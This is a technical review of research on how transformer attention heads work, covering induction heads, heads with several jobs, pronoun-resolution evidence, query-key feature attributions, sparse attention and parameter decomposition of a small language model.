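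Most surprisingly, Chen and colleagues found that models penalized for syntactic attention during only the first 3,000 training steps did better than ordinary BERT for a while, although the advantage stopped being significant with longer training. They think syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which the model learns sooner when syntactic attention is suppressed. If they are right, the heads that are easiest to name aren't always the most useful ones at a given point in training.

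### What induction heads match

Researchers have better grounds for assigning a general role to induction heads, which copy repeated patterns, than to any pronoun head. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head attends from the second A to B and raises the probability that B comes next. It usually relies on a head in an earlier layer that has stored information about A at the position of B. The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so researchers can test it on random tokens.

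The name "induction head" covers several kinds of heads. Kissane and colleagues compared two induction heads in the same layer of GPT-2 small. One attends to a token if the token before it matches the current one, while the other mostly requires at least two matching tokens. When they changed real examples so that only one token matched, the second head's average attention to the token after the match fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the first head's was still 0.43. Models have many induction heads that look redundant, but at least some of them do different things.

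Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found a looser kind of matching in Claude Haiku 3.5, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. HeadVis is a tool for browsing a head's attention over a wide range of text and seeing which features contribute to it. In one poem, a head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" hadn't appeared before, so this wasn't ordinary induction. The query contained a feature for the vowel sound at the end of the line, and the key contained a feature for a line break after a similar sound. The head then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. Other heads match words across languages, opposites, or the first items of two lists. Early layers tend to copy literally, and middle layers match more loosely.

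"Induction head" has therefore come to mean a head that finds an earlier context similar to the current one and uses what followed it. To predict what a given head does, we also need to know what counts as similar, and even that isn't always enough. In the indirect-object circuit, induction heads help indicate where the repeated name first occurred, and the model uses this information to avoid predicting that name.

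### Heads with several jobs

A test on one kind of sentence can't show what a head does on other text. Kissane and colleagues examined the ten autoencoder features most closely associated with each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads. The researchers estimate that about 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks. One late head, for instance, copies digits that appeared earlier and also helps complete web addresses. They confirmed both roles by removing the head, which raised the loss on both tasks more than removing any other head in its layer.

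The 90% figure is a rough estimate because it relies on human judgement about whether ten features are related, and on autoencoders that reproduce the heads' outputs imperfectly. It also depends on how broadly a role is defined, since ten features about different words could all result from one copying rule.

Earlier work found a head in Haiku 3.5 that helps measure the length of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that, on a wider range of text, the same head also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of long words that the tokeniser has split. Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, so it probably has three separate jobs. Someone who had studied only line breaks would have given it a correct but incomplete role. The description of the second job is also too broad, because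 the head attends strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986, and nobody knows why it stops there.

Another head seemed at first to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but on ordinary text it also helped to classify sentiment and follow dialogue, among other things. Its key projection, however, brought together features that were almost at right angles in the residual stream, all for content that the model had marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general function, which is to find the content the model is about to repeat. They aren't fully convinced, because they don't have a description precise enough to test on new examples.

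A third case suggests that testing pronoun heads on templates may not reveal everything they do. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, though one of the cities is actually elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, a certain head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head's weights fit this pattern. Countries and their own cities have somewhat similar residual vectors, but W_Q and W_K reverse this. A country's query has an average similarity of −0.47 to the keys of its own cities, on a scale where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exactly opposite ones. On ordinary text, however, the head was much harder to understand. Some of its strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and Luger and colleagues think they found only part of what it does.

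A head can have several jobs without causing a problem for the network, because it can write along many directions and use different ones for different jobs. A neuron in a feedforward layer writes along a single direction, so later layers can't separate its functions without help from other neurons. We could then give a head a separate role for each kind of input, if we knew all the kinds. Luger and colleagues also suspect that some behaviours are spread over several heads, none of which makes sense alone, but say that nobody has confirmed an example in a real language model.

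### How far the pronoun claim holds

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether models keep track of who a pronoun belongs to. Each text introduces a technician with one pronoun, such as "they", and then a customer with another, such as "she". The model has to choose the right pronoun when the technician comes up again. It could use the pairing of "technician" with "they", repeat the most recent pronoun, or follow the stereotype that technicians are men.

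Trinley and colleagues fitted a combination of these three mechanisms to the choices of ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The combination closely matched how each model divided its probability between the pronouns, with similarity scores from 0.915 to 0.995. Recency and stereotype accounted for most of the match, and leaving out the pairing often made no difference or improved it. The scores should be read with some caution, because in one model each of the three mechanisms scored at least 0.98 on its own. But if the result is right, these models often choose a pronoun without using the pairing that would count as resolving it.

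They then searched six of the models for the heads involved. They selected heads that promoted the technician's pronoun, removed them, and measured accuracy on 50 new examples. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 11 | 94% | 16% | 7 points |
| OLMo-2 7B | 11 | 80% | 16% | 0 |
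| OLMo-2 13B | 16 | 98% | 70% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29 | 88% | 30% | 7 points |
| Gemma-2 9B | 23 | 98% | 86% | 2 points |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11 | 100% | 96% | 4 points |

In three of these models, a few heads are essential for the task. In Llama, removing them did no more damage than removing random heads, which suggests that the task is spread across more heads. The role of heads that repeat recent pronouns was less clear. In OLMo-2 1B, accuracy fell from 80% to 44% only after removing 72 of them, and removing 72 random heads lowered it by 22 points. In Qwen2.5, removing one of these heads raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, apparently because it had been competing with the heads that promote the right pronoun.

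Random heads are a fairly weak control, because most heads contribute little to any particular prediction. The selected heads might also matter for repeating names or following a story. Trinley and colleagues found that stereotypes seem to involve the same heads as the correct pairing, so even on this task the heads do more than resolve pronouns.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows that a large ablation effect can be misleading about what a head does. Removing five heads from Qwen2.5 7B damaged its arithmetic on clock times much more than its performance on other tasks. Restoring the most important head's normal output while the model read the question repaired 82% of the damage caused by removing that head. The heads also contained readable information about the task. However, the most important head seemed to carry general information about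 the question rather than a signal to add or subtract. When Quirke moved its activation from an addition question into a subtraction question, the answer for addition gained no more than it did from a control activation that didn't change the operation. Quirke notes that a signal for the operation might still exist elsewhere in the model. Nobody seems to have tested a pronoun head as strictly.

The evidence that attention heads resolve pronouns varies by model. In BERT, the attention of one head picks out a correct antecedent for 64% of pronouns in real text, but this doesn't show how the head affects the output. In GPT-2 small, patching shows that certain heads carry information about a named person to the position where the model predicts "he" or "she". In Qwen3-1.7B, one head attends from pronouns to the right people in template sentences and has a moderate effect on the next pronoun.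 In two OLMo models and Qwen2.5 7B, small groups of heads are necessary for reusing the right pronoun in short texts about two people. The evidence that heads track syntax is stronger for particular relations, such as direct objects in BERT, and for very small models that learned only verb agreement.

None of the causal experiments shows a single head choosing the right referent in varied text, and none tests the strongest current models. They also don't include sentences like the one about the trophy and the suitcase, where the pronoun matches both nouns in gender and number, and choosing between them requires knowing how objects fit inside each other. For the models studied so far, the evidence supports little more than the claim that a particular head helps carry information about a possible referent in the sentences tested.

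## Can the match between queries and keys be explained feature by feature?

When a head has several jobs, its attention pattern doesn't show which one made it attend to a particular token, because an attention score is a single number. But the score is bilinear, so if either token's residual vector is a sum of parts, the score is the sum of the scores each part would produce separately. Researchers can therefore break a score down into contributions from pairs of features, one at the current token and one at the earlier token.

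### The score as a sum over pairs

Suppose we have a list of features f₁, f₂ and so on. Let their strengths be a₁, a₂, … at the current token and b₁, b₂, … at the earlier one. Leaving errors aside, the score is

sum over all i and j of aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K fⱼ)

The part in brackets is the virtual weight between two features, which depends only on the head. The strengths depend on the text. Since the formula contains W_Q and W_K only as their product, every equivalent version of the head gives the same contributions.

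For example, let the current token be "she", with strength 1 on a pronoun feature and 2 on a female feature. Let the earlier token be "Mary", with strength 1 on a name feature and 1 on the female feature. We can choose four virtual weights and multiply:

| Feature of "she" | Feature of "Mary" | Strengths | Virtual weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pronoun | name | 1 × 1 | 2 | 2 |
| pronoun | female | 1 × 1 | 0 | 0 |
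| female | name | 2 × 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| female | female | 2 × 1 | 1.5 | 3 |

The contributions add up to a score of 4. If "John" has only the name feature, its score is 2 − 1 = 1. Between these two tokens, softmax gives "Mary" 95% of the attention.

The match between pronoun and name adds 2 to the scores of both "Mary" and "John". If we deleted it, the scores would be 2 and −1, and "Mary" would still get 95%. The difference between the names comes from the match between the two female features. Franco and colleagues allow for this in their work on singular vectors by explaining a token's relative attention, which is its score minus the average score of the other tokens. In our example, this leaves only the female–female pair.

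### QK attributions

Kamath and colleagues, at Anthropic, call each pair's contribution a QK attribution. They get their features from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at each layer of Claude Haiku 3.5. For a given head and two tokens, they multiply out all the pairs, including those with the constant and error terms, so the total equals the score. Then they sort the pairs by size and read the descriptions of the features in the largest ones.

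A large model has too many heads to examine them all this way. Kamath and colleagues therefore first calculate how much each head contributes to the effect of one feature on another. They do this by multiplying together both features' strengths, the connection between them through the head's value-output product, and the head's attention from one token to the other.

In one example, Kamath and colleagues ask Haiku to say yes or no to whether the colour of a banana is yellow. It answers "Yes", or "No" if the question says red. Two groups of heads, which the researchers call concordance heads and discordance heads, compare the colour in the question with "banana" directly. They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then make the comparison, but found no clear evidence of this. In concordance heads, a yellow feature in the query and banana features in the key raise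 the score, while a red feature lowers it. In discordance heads, the signs are reversed. Concordance heads that attend to "banana" then output a signal that the property is plausible, while discordance heads that attend to it output a signal that the statement is discordant.

Kamath and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping the yellow question but weakening a yellow feature and adding a red one in the input to these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". This experiment is good evidence that the feature pairs affect the answer, and the explanation gives the query side of these heads a more specific role than "checks facts". The same heads seem to help check that 18 + 5 = 23, where features for numbers five apart interact with features for the number 5. They say more work is needed to find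 out what other properties the heads can check.

Features can also help explain attention that looks arbitrary. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The feature pair that contributed most to this match was an Ivory Coast feature and a Zambia feature at "a". An earlier head had put the Zambia feature there after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, which fits the head's tendency to attend between places that don't belong together. When they substituted the other 51 African countries, the median attention was 0.27, so the pair explains part of the pattern, but not why "Ivory Coast" produces so much attention.

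### Many pairs and unexplained errors

Most attention scores come from more than one pair of query and key features. Kamath and colleagues gave Haiku a text about visiting Aunt Mary Sue that ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". In the heads that attend back to "Sue", a "Mary" feature in the query matches a feature for the token after "Mary" in the key, and a feature for the names of aunts and uncles in the query matches the same feature in the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the names of aunts and uncles, contribute little.

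This pattern shows that the head uses at least two independent directions on each side. If the head compared tokens along only one direction, each pair's contribution would be a query-side number times a key-side number, so two large matches would also produce large cross terms. The constant term in the query also contributes, making these heads attend to names whatever the current token is. Kamath and colleagues call even this account a "dramatic oversimplification".

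A long list of pairs can still have a short description if the pairs follow a pattern. According to a July 2025 update on Transformer Circuits Thread, the query-key product of an induction head favours a key preceded by X when the current token is X. This one rule covers a separate pair for every possible X. A head that uses hundreds of unrelated pairs has no comparably short description.

The error terms cause a different problem because they have no description. If a large contribution involves an error, we know how much it adds to the score but not why. Errors can also block the next step of an explanation. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that certain heads attend to the right option because it has a "correct answer" feature. They could not fully work out how the model had computed this feature, because errors hid the inputs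 that came from other tokens.

A list of feature pairs that is accurate for one text may not predict how the head behaves on another. For example, one head links the two tokens of a year. Its feature pairs match "1" with a three-digit ending, but they don't show that the head stops at 1986.

### Finding the important pairs without prompts

The virtual weights can be computed without running the model on any text, so one could try to describe a head from them alone. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculated them for every pair of features in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models, using each layer's features and the attention heads of the next layer. They then applied softmax to these scores to simulate how a head would divide its attention if every feature were a token. A feature counts as a query specialist if, in at least one head, the feature's top ten keys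 receive more than 95% of this simulated attention.

Features don't compete in this way on real text, where most of them are absent. Liu and Deng therefore removed the specialists while running the model on the texts that activate them most, and compared the effect with that of removing other features of similar size at the same positions. The median effect on the relevant attention was 43 to 2,161 times as large for the specialists, depending on the model and layer. This shows clearly that the weights can be used to find features that can direct attention, although testing a feature on texts chosen to activate it strongly may exaggerate its usual importance.

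The features that matter most for attention may not be the easiest to name. Liu and Deng also tested whether each feature promotes a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold". Only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma models did, and in most layers these had weaker attention scores than the rest. The other features may still have clear meanings, but a list of tokens won't reveal meanings that aren't tied to particular tokens. In Llama's early layers, however, features that recognise particular input tokens could have stronger attention scores than the others.

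An earlier project, *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained two sets of 2,400 features, one for queries and one for keys, to reproduce the attention patterns of a layer of GPT-2 small rather than the full residual stream. The layer has 12 heads, so there are about 69 million possible combinations of query feature, key feature and head. The researchers then trained a mask to delete as many combinations as possible while keeping the attention patterns accurate, and only 25,000 to 51,000 remained.

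They did not select pairs by the size of the virtual weight alone, because a large weight might connect features that are weak or never occur together. The remaining pairs plausibly explained a name mover head from the indirect-object circuit. A query feature for prepositions and conjunctions and another for titles both matched a key feature for names, so the head may be doing several jobs that look like one. But many other features and pairs seemed "extremely opaque".

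Between 80% and 95% of the features in each set were inactive by the end of training. This could mean attention uses few of the features in the residual stream, though the researchers think imperfect training may also be responsible. Either way, a set of features fitted to attention can differ a lot from one fitted to the whole residual stream, and the names researchers give to a head's jobs depend on which set they use.

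Another option is to replace the heads as well. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train a substitute for an attention layer that has thousands of simpler heads. Only a few are active at once, and each writes along a single direction. Neuronpedia's online tool *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* shows heads of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, along with the pairs of features that contribute most to their attention. These heads may be easier to name than the original ones, but the explanation applies to the original model only as far as the substitute matches it.

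### Contrastive covariances

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) start with a property they think a head matches, such as an item's category, and look for the directions in the head's queries and keys that carry it. This method doesn't need a dictionary of features.

To do this, they collect positive pairs, in which the query and key match on the property, and negative pairs, in which they don't. Everything else should be the same on average. For each pair they multiply the query q by the transposed key kᵀ, which gives a table of every entry of q times every entry of k. They average the tables within each group and subtract:

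ΔC = average of q kᵀ over positive pairs − average of q kᵀ over negative pairs

Suppose that queries and keys have two entries. The first is 1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second is always 1. If the two categories are equally common, the averages are

- positive pairs: rows (1, 0) and (0, 1)
- negative pairs: rows (−1, 0) and (0, 1)

The difference has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0). The second entry cancels out because it doesn't depend on whether the categories match, leaving only the category entry. In general, the property may be spread over many entries, so Lee and colleagues apply singular value decomposition to ΔC. The number of large singular values estimates how many dimensions the head uses for the property, and the singular vectors give the directions in query space and key space.

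Lee and colleagues tested the method on single attention heads trained to retrieve one of 16 items by matching two hidden variables. They had constructed the variables, so they knew how many dimensions each should need. The method found the right number of dimensions for each variable when the head had enough for both. Swapping the parts of two items' keys that carried both variables moved all the attention from one item to the other, while swapping random parts of the same size had much less effect. The method became unreliable when the head had too few dimensions and stored the variables in superposition.

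Another, less obvious problem was that a toy head with enough room often treated the components of one variable independently. The method correctly found the variable the researchers had defined, but the head was using smaller units.

Lee and colleagues then examined Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. One kind of head picks out the items in a list that belong to a requested category. The categories tested were fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, and each needed only one dimension. Changing the keys within this five-dimensional space moved only part of the attention from, for example, a fruit to an animal, so these heads must also use something else.

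In another test, the text listed which box each of nine objects was in, and the model had to output the location of one of them. The heads used the position of the object-box pair in the list, which took two or three dimensions, and the identity of the object, which took nine or ten. Changing either one moved some attention to a different box, and changing both moved most of it.

The score is linear in the query, so it can be split into a part due to position, a part due to identity and a remainder. In the example that Lee and colleagues plot, the head relies more on identity than on position, perhaps because identity has more dimensions. Some of the score remains unexplained. The split also shows that the head assigns some score to wrong boxes, which is hard to see after softmax.

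However, these shares depend on more than the head's behaviour. If the two kinds of information overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever one the researchers remove first. The split also depends on which directions in query space are at right angles, which can differ between equivalent versions of W_Q. The experiments that move attention are therefore better evidence for the two kinds of information than the shares.

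We could use the same method to look for pronoun resolution. The positive pairs would match a token after "tired" or "wide" with the right noun, the negative pairs would match it with the other noun, and we would balance grammar and word order between the two sets. But we would have to choose this property in advance, so the method can show that a head distinguishes the referents but not what else the head does.

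### From the score to the output

A complete explanation of attention also has to include the competition between tokens and the information the head moves. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) try to include both. They use one dictionary for an attention layer's input and another for each head's output, then look for rules that predict when an output feature is active.

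For a current feature q, an earlier feature k and an output feature u, they calculate

attention score = qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K k

value score = kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

If both are positive, the resulting rule is that an earlier k followed by a current q activates u. For example, one output feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small is active when an earlier "If" is followed by "then".

There are 24,576 input features, so each head has about 604 million possible pairs. Friedman and colleagues narrowed these down to 10,000 candidates for each output feature and ranked them by their weights or by their effect on a small set of texts. Around 100 rules were enough to describe most output features well, though they worked less well in later layers. The test was fairly easy, since it compared texts that activate a feature most strongly with random texts that don't activate it at all. A list of 100 rules is also a long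 description, unless someone can find what the rules have in common.

Because tokens compete for attention, an output feature can depend on a token being absent. One output feature is active at "com" when "://" occurs earlier, as in most web addresses. "://" has an attention score of 0.079 with "com" and a value score of 0.119. "twitter" has a higher attention score with "com", 0.097, but a value score of −0.007. If "twitter" is in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and contributes almost nothing, so the output feature is suppressed. Someone who looked only at texts that activate the feature would probably conclude that it detects web addresses and miss this exception.

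Friedman and colleagues found a possible distractor of this kind for most of the features they examined, and for more than a quarter even in the first layer. Adding distracting words to real texts weakened the output features there. They also found features that depend on how often a word occurs, such as one that is more active when "games" appears several times. A list of query-key pairs can't show this by itself, because the result depends on how attention is shared among all the tokens.

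Their rules assume that the feature that attracts a head's attention is also the feature whose information it moves. Friedman and colleagues point out that this may be wrong. A head that detects whether the previous word is an adjective could attend to that word because of its position and copy information about its part of speech. We would then learn nothing about adjectives by explaining the attention score. The method of Kamath and colleagues has a similar gap. It lists negative contributions at other tokens, but someone has to look through them to find out which competing tokens affected the result.

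### Making attention sparse after training

Explanations would be simpler if fewer tokens and heads were involved. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) therefore change the model so that most connections between tokens disappear. The weight matrices can stay dense, unlike those in a network trained with most of its weights at zero.

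They give each head an on-off gate for every pair of tokens. The gate opens at random, with a higher probability if the query and key have a larger dot product. A closed gate blocks the information that softmax would otherwise let through. Further training then reduces

expected number of open gates, subject to prediction loss ≤ a chosen target

The training program automatically puts more pressure on the gates to close when the loss is below the target, and less when the loss is above it.

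| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Connections still in use | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended up within 0.01 of their targets. In a typical head of the sparse GPT-2, most tokens don't attend to anything, whereas the comma in the trophy example had to attend to something.

The remaining connections were easier to study. On a task that involves copying a letter sequence, Draye and colleagues needed 9 heads to account for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across several tasks in the two models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between components. Explaining how one feature affects another in the sparse GPT-2 took, on average, 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens within heads. This makes it much more practical to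 list the features behind each match.

The low loss shows that GPT-2 can predict text almost as well with very few connections between tokens. But the further training also changed the weights, so the original model may have relied on the other connections. The new model uses the 9 heads to copy letters, and the original may do it differently. The GPT-2 experiments also used sequences of only 64 tokens, and longer texts might need more connections.

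Draye and colleagues examined how the sparse GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". Five heads carry 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer, compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2. In these five heads, the queries depend mainly on features for bracketed tokens, while the keys depend on features for "opposite" and "large". Draye and colleagues consider this consistent with what Kamath and colleagues found when Haiku completed a similar sentence in French. But in Haiku, weakening "opposite" features in the queries reduced the right answer most. W_Q and W_K therefore seem to have different roles in the two models, even though both models attend to an adjective and produce its opposite.

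## Can the weight matrices be split into parts with separate jobs?

Parameter decomposition splits the weight matrices into simple parts that add up to the originals. Researchers hope that each part has one job, even if the whole matrix has many. Breaking an attention score down into feature pairs, by contrast, does not split W_Q and W_K themselves.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, splits all the attention and feedforward matrices of a small language model into parts with separate jobs. The method is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published the paper in May 2026.

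### Rank-one subcomponents

A subcomponent consists of two vectors, a read direction v and a write direction u. Given an input x, it takes the dot product v · x and outputs that multiple of u. It has rank one, which means that its output always lies along a single direction. VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. In the trophy head, W_K splits naturally into two subcomponents. One reads the number that marks nouns and writes (1.5, 0), and the other reads the number that marks commas and writes (0, 1). W_Q has only one, which reads the number that marks "it" and writes (2, 0).

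There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum like this. Singular value decomposition picks one in which the directions are at right angles, whatever the rest of the network does with them. Bushnaq and colleagues want parts that affect the network's output separately, so they set four requirements:

- The parts add up to the original matrix.
- On any input, the network needs as few of them as possible.
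- Removing any combination of the other parts leaves the output on that input unchanged.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

A matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so features in superposition can have parts of their own.

Two earlier methods introduced most of these ideas. Attribution-based parameter decomposition split a network into parts that were each as large as the network itself, which takes a lot of memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition used rank-one pieces of single matrices and tested them by removing random combinations. Researchers tried both mainly on toy networks with known mechanisms, though some also applied the stochastic version to one layer of GPT-2 small. VPD mainly adds a search for the combinations whose removal does the most damage and a penalty on parts that the network needs too often.

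### Causal importance

A subcomponent can be active without affecting anything. In the original trophy text, removing the query subcomponent makes "it" attend to "trophy" much less. If we replace "trophy" with a second comma, "it" still has the query (2, 0), but no key matches that query, so all the scores are zero whether or not we remove the subcomponent.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use two measures. The activation of a subcomponent is the length of u times v · x, which is 2 for "it" in both texts. Its causal importance, g, is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the network's output depends on the subcomponent at a given token. If later layers use what the trophy head adds, g should be 1 in the original text and 0 in the text with two commas. VPD trains a second neural network to predict g for every subcomponent at every token from the activations of the network under study.

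To check these predictions, the training program multiplies each subcomponent by a number m, called a mask, and runs the network with the altered matrices:

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mask lies between its subcomponent's importance, g, and 1, so a subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays intact and one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from none to full. The remainder Δ also has a mask and always counts as unimportant. The program then compares the altered network's predictions with the original ones using the KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

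The complete loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

- the KL divergence with adversarially chosen masks
- the KL divergence with random masks
- the total of gᵖ over all subcomponents, averaged over tokens, where p is a positive constant
- a similar total in which each gᵖ is multiplied by log₂(1 + n), where n is the sum of that subcomponent's gᵖ over the whole batch of text
- the size of Δ

The logarithmic term is there because a rank-one part isn't necessarily simple. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents did two unrelated jobs, one when v · x was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. Suppose one subcomponent does two jobs, each needed at 7 different tokens. Without the logarithm, the total penalty is 14 whether or not we split the subcomponent in two. With the logarithm, splitting it lowers the penalty from 14 × log₂ 15, or about 55, to 2 × 7 × log₂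 8 = 42. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident that this is the best measure of simplicity, and say that the field lacks a principled one.

### Why choose the ablations adversarially?

VPD requires the network to give the right output whichever combination of unimportant parts is removed. If the output only had to be right with all of them removed at once, VPD could create a separate part for each training example that produces the right answer to that example, and mark it as important only there. One more part, never marked as important, would make the parts add up to the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this decomposition would match every output but would only be a lookup table, unrelated to how the network works. The stricter requirement rules it out because the parts for other examples could be present too, and would make the output wrong.

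Nobody can test every combination, and random ones can miss serious problems. For example, 100 supposedly unimportant parts might include 50 that each raise a certain logit by 1 and 50 that each lower it by 1. Removing all 100 leaves the logit unchanged. Giving each a random strength between 0 and 1 typically changes the logit by about 3, since most of the effects still cancel. But removing only the 50 parts that lower the logit raises it by 50. VPD looks for combinations like this by gradient ascent, which adjusts the masks in small steps to increase the error. Training then changes the subcomponents and their importance values to reduce it.

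Such a search can also be too strict. Even parts that normally don't matter interfere with each other slightly, and a long enough search can combine enough of this interference to change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues haven't settled how robust an explanation needs to be, but they suggest it should at least hold up under the removals researchers are likely to make in practice.

### A language model in 10,000 pieces

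For the experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a transformer with 67 million parameters, four layers and six attention heads per layer. They allowed VPD up to 38,912 subcomponents for the model's 24 attention and feedforward matrices. Of these subcomponents, 9,972 were live, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. On average, the network needed 205 subcomponents at each token.

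Layer 1 is the second layer, since numbering starts at 0. Its query matrix, which contains the query projections of all six heads, has only 15 live subcomponents, compared with 48 in the key matrix, 97 in the output matrix and 226 in the value matrix. Each subcomponent has rank one, so the 15 add up to a matrix of rank 15 at most, while a matrix of this size can have a rank of 768. By VPD's standard, the rest of the query matrix can be removed on ordinary text.

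Many of the live subcomponents respond to recognisable kinds of text, such as coordinating conjunctions or words about time. Bushnaq and colleagues also varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number. About 6,500 to 7,000 were in use each time, by a slightly different count. This stability is a good sign, because the number of parts we find should depend on the network and not on how many we allow. Transcoders, in contrast, used nearly all their available features, often by splitting a general feature into narrower ones.

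The pieces don't reproduce the network perfectly, though. The last column of this table shows how far into training the original network was when it had the same loss as the pieces.

| Version of the network | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| original | 2.71 | 100% |
| all subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
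| only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 205 subcomponents per token therefore describe a network about as good as the original was after 12% of its training. The 0.23 difference in loss probably reflects much of what a model learns late in training.

Adversarial masks do much more damage. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives about 67, so the longer searches destroyed most of what the model could do by altering only parts that VPD had marked as unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues call the decomposition "clearly not at all robust" to 160 steps of the search, but think a much more robust one is possible.

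### A query subcomponent for "it is" and "there is"

The subcomponents of W_Q and W_K also split up the attention scores. For a current token x and an earlier token y, each pair of a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent contributes

(v_Q · x) × (u_Q · R u_K) × (v_K · y)

to the score of a head, where R is the rotation for the distance between the tokens. The factor in the middle depends only on the weights and the distance, and the other two depend on the text.

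This formula avoids much of the ambiguity in W_Q. Rewriting the queries and keys with an invertible matrix changes the write directions but not the read directions or the formula's middle factor. Claims about what a query subcomponent reads and which key subcomponents it matches therefore remain true if we carry the subcomponents over to the rewritten head.

Bushnaq and colleagues examined several pairs in layer 1, which they identify by number.

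| Query | Key | Where the key is active | What the pair contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 308 | 218 | "it" | attention from verbs like "is" to "it" |
| 308 | 485 | mainly "there", also "here" and "it" | attention from verbs like "is" to these words |
| 316 | 329 | almost everywhere | attention to the last few tokens |
| 316 | 119 | punctuation, line breaks and some common words | attention to earlier boundaries in the text |

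Query 308 is active on most copulas, which are verbs that link a subject to a description, such as "is", "seems", "remain" and "becomes". But its causal importance is usually high only when the copula follows "it", "there" or "here". In "she is" or "they are", it tends to be active but have little causal importance.

This is because query 308 interacts most strongly with keys 218 and 485, mainly in head 3 and less in head 5. If neither key is active earlier in the text, the query has little to match, as with the query of "it" in our text with two commas. Key 218 responds to any "it", and key 485 responds most strongly to "there". The two overlap, but only key 218 responds to "it" in "make it probable", for example.

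Query 308 makes copulas attend to earlier instances of "it", "there" and "here", whether or not they belong together. This is more accurate than saying that the query recognises constructions like "it is unusual" and "there is a problem", where "it" and "there" don't refer to anything. Key 218 tends to be more important for this kind of "it", but the key also matters in "It is mine", where "it" does refer to something. The pair can also make a copula late in a text attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

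Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model uses this information because different constructions lead to different kinds of text, but they haven't traced what later layers do with the information. The value subcomponents that tend to matter on the same tokens seem to carry information about both grammar and content, which doesn't rule out many possible uses. There is therefore much better evidence about which tokens and keys query 308 responds to than about what it is for.

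This subcomponent helps process "it" but doesn't fit the usual account of pronouns, because the verb supplies the query, "it" supplies the key, and no noun is involved.

### A query subcomponent that is almost always active

Query 316 is important at 96.7% of tokens, so it can't depend much on what the current token is. It usually interacts with key 329, which is important at 99.8% of tokens. Their interaction is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. Together they make heads attend to recent tokens, regardless of what those tokens are.

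Head 1 attends to the previous token most, giving it about 60% of its attention on average, and would normally be called a "previous-token head". But query 316 has substantial weights in other heads too, and when Bushnaq and colleagues ablated it, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them. Ablating any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on average attention. The heads seem to copy mostly different information from the tokens they attend to, although the evidence for this is weak. If they do, several heads share one rule for where to attend so that they can move more information than one head could.

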